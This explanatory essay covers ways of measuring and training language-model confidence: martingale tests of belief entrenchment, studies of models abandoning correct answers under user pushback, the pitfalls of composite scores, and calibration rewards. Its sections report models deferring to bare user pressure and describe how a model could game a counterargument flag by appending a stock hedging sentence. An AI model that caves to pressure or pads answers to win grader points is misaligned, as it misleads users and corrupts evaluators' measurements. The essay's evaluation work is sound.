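A coherent reasoner can expect its confidence to change, but not to rise or fall on average. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a claim and is about to read an argument that is equally likely to support or oppose it. The model can coherently move to 80% after a supporting argument and 60% after an opposing one, because the average is still 70%. If it would instead move to 85% after a supporting argument and 68% after an opposing one, its current confidence is incoherent, because the average is 76.5% and it should already be that confident.

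The two changes don't have to be the same size. If the argument has an 80% chance of being supportive, confidence of 70% can coherently rise to 72% or fall to 62%, since 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 62 = 70. An argument that the model already expects should barely change its confidence. A model that raises and rebuts an objection in every answer, and is always more confident afterwards, could have predicted the increase.

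Statisticians call a quantity with no predictable drift a *martingale*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They fitted a line across many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, which should be close to zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 90% gains 8 points more per reasoning step than one that starts at 10%.

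The questions were event forecasts, opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves that took the opposite side. This table averages the published scores, with 18 combinations of model and prompt in each cell:

| Questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
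|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | +0.037 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | +0.102 | +0.072 |
| Paper decisions | +0.057 | +0.143 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant. For every model and prompt, the score was higher on opinions than on forecasts. Entrenchment therefore seems worse on opinion questions, where evaluators have no answer key to help them detect it.

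GPT-4o produced these scores by reading the reasoning and rating the belief it expressed at each step, so they don't measure stated confidence. Its ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two people and three other models, but all the raters could share a weakness. If a model takes a side from the start but states it more plainly as it writes, its belief will appear to strengthen even though it hasn't changed. Asking the model for its confidence at each step, in separate calls, would provide a useful comparison.

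In the forecasts, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores, which is evidence that the score reflects poor judgement. He et al. acknowledge that they didn't show this for paper decisions, and they couldn't test it on opinions.

The score can also miss some kinds of incoherence. If every belief rises by 5 points regardless of where it starts, the slope is zero, so the evaluator should also report the average change. Random errors in the starting belief push the score down, because a starting belief rated too high will usually look lower at the next step. Such errors can't explain the positive scores, but they could hide real entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the Martingale Score to agents' beliefs and uses earlier beliefs to correct for these errors.

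The same paper uses a second test, from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, that can detect overreaction. It compares how much a belief moves, measured by the sum of its squared changes, with how much its uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), falls. For a coherent reasoner, the two should be equal on average. The coherent move from 70% to 80% or 60% has a squared change of 0.01, and average uncertainty also falls by 0.01, from 0.21 to 0.20. A model that drops from 70% to 40% after one message and returns to 70% after the next has no net drift, but its squared changes total 0.18 and its uncertainty hasn't fallen. If this happens on many questions, the model is overreacting.

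*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the no-drift rule to a model's successive answers to the same question. Those answers contain no outside evidence, so the model's probabilities shouldn't shift systematically as it produces more of them. An evaluator can test this on any contested question without writing any arguments.

### Whether considering objections improves confidence

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that thinking of objections can make people less overconfident. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In one experiment, they listed reasons for and against each answer before choosing, and their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In another, they chose an answer first and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it or one of each, and only the reasons against it helped.

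Results from He and colleagues suggest that telling a model to think critically doesn't help much on contested questions. When reasoning step by step about opinions, models scored an average of 0.095 with a prompt to challenge their initial beliefs and 0.100 without it. The difference was larger on forecasts, where the averages were 0.018 with the prompt and 0.031 without it.

Debate eliminated the average drift on forecasts and reduced it somewhat on opinions, but more than doubled it on paper decisions. Individual debate scores were noisy. For example, DeepSeek V3's score of −0.093 on forecasts was not statistically significant. A score near zero also does not mean that the final answer is accurate, since a model that never changed its answer would score zero too.

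An evaluator could repeat the 1980 experiment with a model by having it write an objection to its answer, a supporting reason, or unrelated text of the same length before it states its confidence. The evaluator should start with questions that have an answer key, because they show whether a change in confidence is an improvement. If confidence falls by 10 points on both correct and wrong answers, an overconfident model will look better calibrated, but subtracting 10 points from every confidence score would have the same effect. If confidence falls by 5 points on correct answers and 20 on wrong ones, writing the objection has helped the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That would be a good reason to use the method on contested questions too.

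### What happens when a user objects

Models often give up correct answers when a user disagrees, sometimes even when the user gives no reason. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. After each model answered, they presented a different answer, taken from another model, as a follow-up from the user. The original answer was correct in about half the cases, and the rival answer was correct in the rest. The table shows how often the models switched, averaged over all eight.

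| How the rival answer appeared | Switched from a correct answer | Switched from a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original, with no user objecting | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Follow-up with the full argument | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Follow-up with half the argument removed | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Formal follow-up with only the answer | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
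| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

Arguments clearly mattered, because models switched far more often after a full argument than after a formal message containing only the answer. But they switched most often after the bluntest message, which gave no reason. The models may have treated "The answer should be C" as an instruction or as a correction from someone with the answer key, so some of the switching may not have been deference.

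Models distinguished good objections from bad ones best when they saw both answers side by side. Kim and Khashabi call the difference in the last column a net gain in accuracy, but because half the original answers were correct, the actual gain is about half that difference, roughly 12 points for the side-by-side comparison. They recorded only whether the answer changed, so a model that kept its answer but lost most of its confidence would count as unchanged.

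*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence using token probabilities. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictitious, so they could control its advice and compare Gemma's response with the correct Bayesian update.

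Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have on average, while supporting advice had close to the right effect (1.1 times). In this example, a shift 2.58 times the correct size would lower the model's confidence to about 37%. It would also break the no-drift rule. A model that is 80% confident should expect the adviser to agree 62% of the time, so with Gemma's average overreactions, its expected confidence after hearing the advice would be about 71% instead of 80%.

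Advice with 50% accuracy gives no information on a question with two options, yet Gemma usually followed it when its initial confidence was below about 77%. With 60% accurate advice, a Bayesian would switch only if its confidence were below 60%, but Gemma's switching point was about 92%. With 70% accurate advice, the Bayesian threshold is 70% and Gemma's was about 96%.

Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. Its confidence was 21 points too high on average, even when the follow-up contained no advice. In an ordinary conversation, the model can see both its earlier answer and the user's objection, so the two effects may partly cancel. Evaluators therefore need a neutral follow-up as a baseline.

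Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured ECE before and after a persuasive message challenged the model's answer. These are the results for stated confidence:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.151 → 0.321 | 0.417 → 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.202 → 0.355 | 0.339 → 0.458 |
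| Gemma 2 9B | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.150 → 0.198 | 0.481 → 0.474 |

Calibration got worse in eight of the nine comparisons. Llama abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, as measured by token probabilities. Higher confidence after a challenge is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has reconsidered well. Zhang and colleagues tested small models with messages designed to persuade them, so the results don't show how calibration changes after a user makes a valid correction.

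### Separating good arguments from pressure

A fall in confidence after an objection could mean that the model recognised a good argument or that it gave in. To find out which, an evaluator can write matched follow-ups that differ only in the quality of their reasoning. This invented example shows the average change in stated confidence, in percentage points, for two models:

| Follow-up | Model X | Model Y |
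|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to state confidence again | −1 | −1 |
| Empty objection ("I really don't think that's right") | −3 | −18 |
| Objection with an obvious flaw | −5 | −19 |
| Valid objection | −20 | −20 |

Both models lose 20 points after a valid objection, so that test alone doesn't distinguish them. The effect of pressure is the empty result minus the neutral one, which is 2 points for Model X and 17 for Model Y. The effect of the argument is the valid result minus the empty one, which is 17 points for Model X and 2 for Model Y.

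All the objections should have the same length, tone and conclusion and appear to come from the same person. The table quotes only the start of the empty objection, which would need to keep repeating its disagreement until it was as long as the others. In Kim and Khashabi's study, by contrast, the full arguments came in formal messages and the casual messages were short, so wording and content changed together.

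On contested questions, people from both sides should judge which objections are valid, without seeing how the model responded. The evaluator should also test objections to both positions. If a model loses confidence in a car ban after a valid objection, but stays just as confident in keeping cars after an equally strong one, it may simply favour one side.

The counterargument flag allows another test. If a model's answer has already raised an objection and replied to it, a user who repeats that objection adds almost nothing new, so the model's confidence should barely change. If it falls sharply, the evaluator should compare the fall with the one after an empty objection. A similar fall suggests that the model gave way to pressure, while a much larger one suggests that it hadn't taken the objection into account when it stated its confidence, even though its answer earned a "yes" for acknowledging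 a counterargument.

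## Combining the fields into a score, and what happens when they are rewarded

Evaluators who want to rank models often average several measures into one *composite* score. In this invented example, the composite is the average of accuracy, 1 minus the Brier score (so that higher is better), and the flag rate, which is the share of answers that are marked "yes" for acknowledging a counterargument.

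| | Accuracy | Brier score | 1 − Brier | Flag rate | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Model B wins easily, even though it gets fewer questions right and has a worse Brier score. The flag rates differ by 0.55, while accuracy differs by 0.06 and the Brier scores by only 0.02, so the flag decides the ranking. Giving the flag less weight doesn't help much. If it has weight *w* and the other two measures share the rest equally, the models tie when

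0.04 × (1 − w) = 0.55 × w

The 0.04 is Model A's average lead on the two measures tied to correctness. The solution is 0.068, so a flag weight of about 7% is enough to put Model B ahead.

Rescaling the measures to have the same spread across models would put Model A ahead, but the ranking would then depend on which other models are compared. Adding a third model with an accuracy of 0.20, a Brier score of 0.50 and a flag rate of 0.60 would widen the spread of accuracy and Brier scores so much that Model B would lead again.

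The composite also counts accuracy twice, because the Brier score depends on it. Both models get about 0.05 on the skill score, which compares a model's stated confidence with always stating its overall accuracy. Model A's confidence is therefore hardly more useful than Model B's, although Model A is more accurate.

The choice of grader can also change a composite. In *Autorubric*, which introduces an open-source framework for grading against written criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models grade three research systems on 931 yes/no criteria. The weighted share of criteria that OpenAI's system met was 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. That 0.15 difference is at least twice the gap between OpenAI's system and Google's under either grader (0.07 and 0.04). The graders also disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with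 14% to 15% of those about enumeration and depth, so a counterargument flag may be one of the noisier parts of a composite.

### Reporting the fields without averaging them

Separate reporting avoids these problems and needs only a small table. This one assumes 1,000 settled questions with an answer key and 1,000 contested ones, and the two invented models have the same overall flag rates as before.

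| Measure | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Settled | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.03 |
| Brier score | Settled | 0.20 ± 0.015 | 0.22 ± 0.015 |
| Skill score | Settled | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | Settled | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Specific objection (flag) | Contested | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| Specific objection (flag) | Settled | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
| Objection left unanswered | Settled | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.03 |
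| Grader agreement on the flag (kappa) | Both | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Model B's high flag rate now looks much less impressive, because the model raises an objection to almost everything and leaves one unanswered in 31% of its responses to settled questions. Its accuracy is clearly lower than Model A's, but the difference in Brier scores could be due to chance.

Some evaluators will still need a score for each answer. They can apply the flag only to contested questions, and *Autorubric* has a mechanism that would work for this. It adds the weights of the criteria an answer meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the total of the positive weights. If a grader marks a criterion "cannot assess", one setting drops that criterion from both sums.

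Suppose a correct answer has weight 3 and a specific objection has weight 1. On a settled question, a correct answer with no objection would score 3/4, losing points for being direct. Dropping the objection criterion raises the score to 3/3. The evaluator could also subtract 1 point for an unanswered objection, so a correct answer with false balance would score 2/3. The evaluator should use the question's label to decide when to drop the criterion, because a grader who has read the answer might be swayed by it.

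On contested questions, requiring the counterargument flag is safer than awarding points for it. An answer without a specific objection fails, and any other answer gets the score that blind raters give its reasoning. Adding a second or third objection then doesn't raise the score by itself.

The most cautious option is to use the flag only as a diagnostic and leave it out of the score. An evaluator might use it to find answers worth reading, or to notice that a new model raises objections to settled facts twice as often as the last one. This works best if evaluators also ignore the flag rate when choosing between models, because developers then have less reason to raise it.

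### Training a model on its stated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers often give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess then scores as high as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared confidence error from the point for correctness:

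reward = y − (p − y)²

As before, *y* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *p* is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *q*, and its expected reward is then

q − q(1 − q) = q²

This expected reward rises with *q*, so the model also earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the point for correctness, the expected reward would be −q(1 − q). An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would then earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

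A logarithmic score creates the same incentive even with the point for correctness. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the 0 for a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness always prevents this if the scoring rule is bounded, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic score but avoids the problem by keeping the answer fixed. The model answers first, and training changes only how it produces the confidence that follows. The method also caps confidence just short of 0% and 100% so that a single mistake can't bring an infinite penalty. Accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 63.1%. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone can make answers less accurate, but that doesn't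 seem to apply when the answer is fixed.

Supervised fine-tuning can use a proper scoring rule too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, look at the probability the model gives to every confidence value from 0 to 100 and average the squared error over all of them:

loss = Σ P(model states c) × (c − y)²

If a model has a 60% chance of stating 90% and a 40% chance of stating 50%, and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586.

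The table shows expected calibration error for the three methods. RLCR is the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and its "before" column is for a model trained only to answer correctly.

| Method and model | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA, the training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Six other benchmarks | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, the training task | 0.35 | 0.02 |
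| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA and four others | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA and four others | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | HotpotQA and four others | 0.44 | 0.19 |

ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03, an impressive improvement from a very poor starting point. The correctness-only model had 63.0% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.50, and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37, which is what it would get by stating 100% every time. RLCR had similar accuracy (62.1%), an AUROC of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.21, so its skill score is about 0.11. Training removed nearly all the overconfidence on this task, but the model's stated confidence scored only modestly better than a constant 62% would.

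Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tasks. RLCR's ECE was 0.21 on the six other benchmarks, and Rewarding Doubt didn't improve ECE on CommonsenseQA, although its AUROC there rose from 0.54 to 0.64. An evaluator should therefore find out which tasks a developer used for confidence training and test the model on different ones. These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size for the largest models.

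### Why high starting confidence is hard to correct

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model actually states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three models before confidence training, and each gave fewer than 5% of its responses a confidence below 50%. The researchers show that the training push towards a confidence value depends on how often the model already states it:

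push = P(model states c) × (expected reward for c − average expected reward)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and states 95% confidence in 98 of every 100 attempts and 30% in the other two. The gradient towards stating 30% is 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. ConfTuner's loss covers every confidence value, including those the model hasn't stated, but its gradient has the same form, so a model that nearly always states the same confidence at the start should change slowly under that method too.

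The effect remained after RLCR training. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final maths results, RLCR's AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model, so the researchers' statement that RLCR failed to improve discrimination during training seems too strong.

To fix this, the researchers fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the correct ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The researchers then sample equally from every target value, because 61% of the targets are exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns confidence from all the responses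 but reasoning only from the correct ones.

Adding the fine-tuning before five kinds of confidence-based reinforcement learning, including RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, lowered average ECE from 0.18 to 0.13 on maths and from 0.32 to 0.18 on other subjects, and raised accuracy slightly. Without reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning lowered ECE on other subjects from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The confidence had become worse at identifying errors, which a developer who reported only ECE would have missed.

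Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B with almost no low-confidence examples. He had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set each question's confidence target, from 5% to 95%, by how many of the ten answers were correct. Following his pre-registered plan, he kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, and nearly all of those had high targets. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

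He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which wasn't part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets got 0.501. But the model now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and it was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points below the original. Training on wrong answers can't fully explain this loss, because accuracy fell just as much when he trained only on correct ones.

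### Why a stock sentence earns the flag

Under a proper scoring rule, a model can't improve its expected score by stating the same high confidence on every answer, because wrong answers then lower its score. The counterargument flag has no such penalty. If a "yes" adds 0.1 to the reward, a model can add "However, some people disagree" to every answer and gain 0.1 each time from a lenient grader, whether or not the answer is correct.

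RLCR training shows how such a sentence could spread. It generates 32 responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the reward included a point for the flag, a response with the stock sentence would outscore an otherwise equal one, and training would reinforce the sentence until nearly every response included it. The point would then cancel out within each group and no longer affect training. The flag would also stop helping an evaluator tell answers apart, because nearly all of them would get a "yes".

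Developers can already use scores on written criteria as rewards, as Rao and Callison-Burch demonstrate with reinforcement learning. But rewarding a model for including a passage may not make the passage specific, as a maths experiment by Damani and colleagues illustrates. Their reward required each response to include a section analysing its uncertainty, but no grader scored the section's content. The model's calibration improved, yet its analyses were generic and often didn't mention particular steps in the solution. The analyses may have been generic from the start, so this doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the criterion.

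To get more specific uncertainty analyses, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples that paired its own solutions with analyses from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. AUROC on maths rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. On HotpotQA, the analyses improved calibration modestly. Leaving them out raised RLCR's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write them lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding the confidence number rather than from having the model list its doubts.

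Stricter grading makes it harder to get the flag with a stock sentence, but a model could still write "Some drivers would be annoyed, but they would get used to it." This reaches level 4 of the coding guide because it contains a specific objection and a reply. Comparing objections with a reference list of the strongest ones would reveal that this one is weak. A quicker check is to move the objection into an answer on another topic. If it still makes sense there, it probably has little to do with the original question.

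Another option is to compare a model's answers to opposing requests. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on deliberately slanted political texts, with a label in each prompt describing the slant. They then gave the model an "unbiased" label that it hadn't seen in training and ran Anthropic's paired political test. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels. The original model, without this fine-tuning, scored 82.0%.

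Harris and colleagues report hedging as the difference between the two answers in each pair. A grading model rated both answers from 1 to 5, and the average difference was 1.31 with labels and 1.67 without. This doesn't show whether the labels made the model hedge more or less, since ratings of 1 and 1 give the same difference as 5 and 5. Adding a stock sentence to every answer would do little to improve this measure, but a model could get a perfect score by hedging equally heavily in both answers. Developers should therefore report the average level of hedging beside the difference. Harris and colleagues also caution that their grader came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training texts.

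### How expressed doubt affects other scores

A grader may react to doubt even when scoring something else, such as helpfulness. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that standard reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers during training, favour answers with high stated confidence. A developer who combines such a model with a calibration reward may be training confidence in opposite directions.

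The 2024 paper also proposed two ways to correct the reward model. In trivia tests by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, models trained with these corrections had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, close to the original model's 0.35. Rewarding calibration directly worked far better. Current graders may also be less sensitive to wording than those reward models were. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, rewording the qualifiers swayed model graders less than any other change.

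The evidence on human readers is indirect. In Chen and colleagues' study, conversations that the grader rated higher for hedging and tradeoffs were less persuasive. The people in Stray and colleagues' study liked balanced answers nearly as much as answers that took their side. Readers may therefore find an answer that expresses doubt less persuasive without disliking it, but neither study isolates the effect of doubt.

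An evaluator can test this directly by adding the same sentence of doubt to correct and wrong answers and having graders rate both versions for helpfulness. Different graders should see the two versions so that nobody notices the edit. This invented table shows the change in rating on a 5-point scale:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader X | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Grader Y | −0.4 | +0.4 |

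Grader X penalises doubt whether or not it is justified. On average, it would score a model that expresses doubt in 60% of its answers 0.2 points lower than an otherwise identical model that does so in 10%. Grader Y gives wrong answers a higher score when they express doubt, which is what we would want from someone who can check the answer.

To limit this effect, the evaluator can collect stated confidence in a separate call and keep it out of the text that graders see. Grading each criterion separately, as *Autorubric* does, also makes a verdict on counterarguments less likely to influence the helpfulness score. Doubt expressed in the answer itself should stay, because removing it would change what the user reads.
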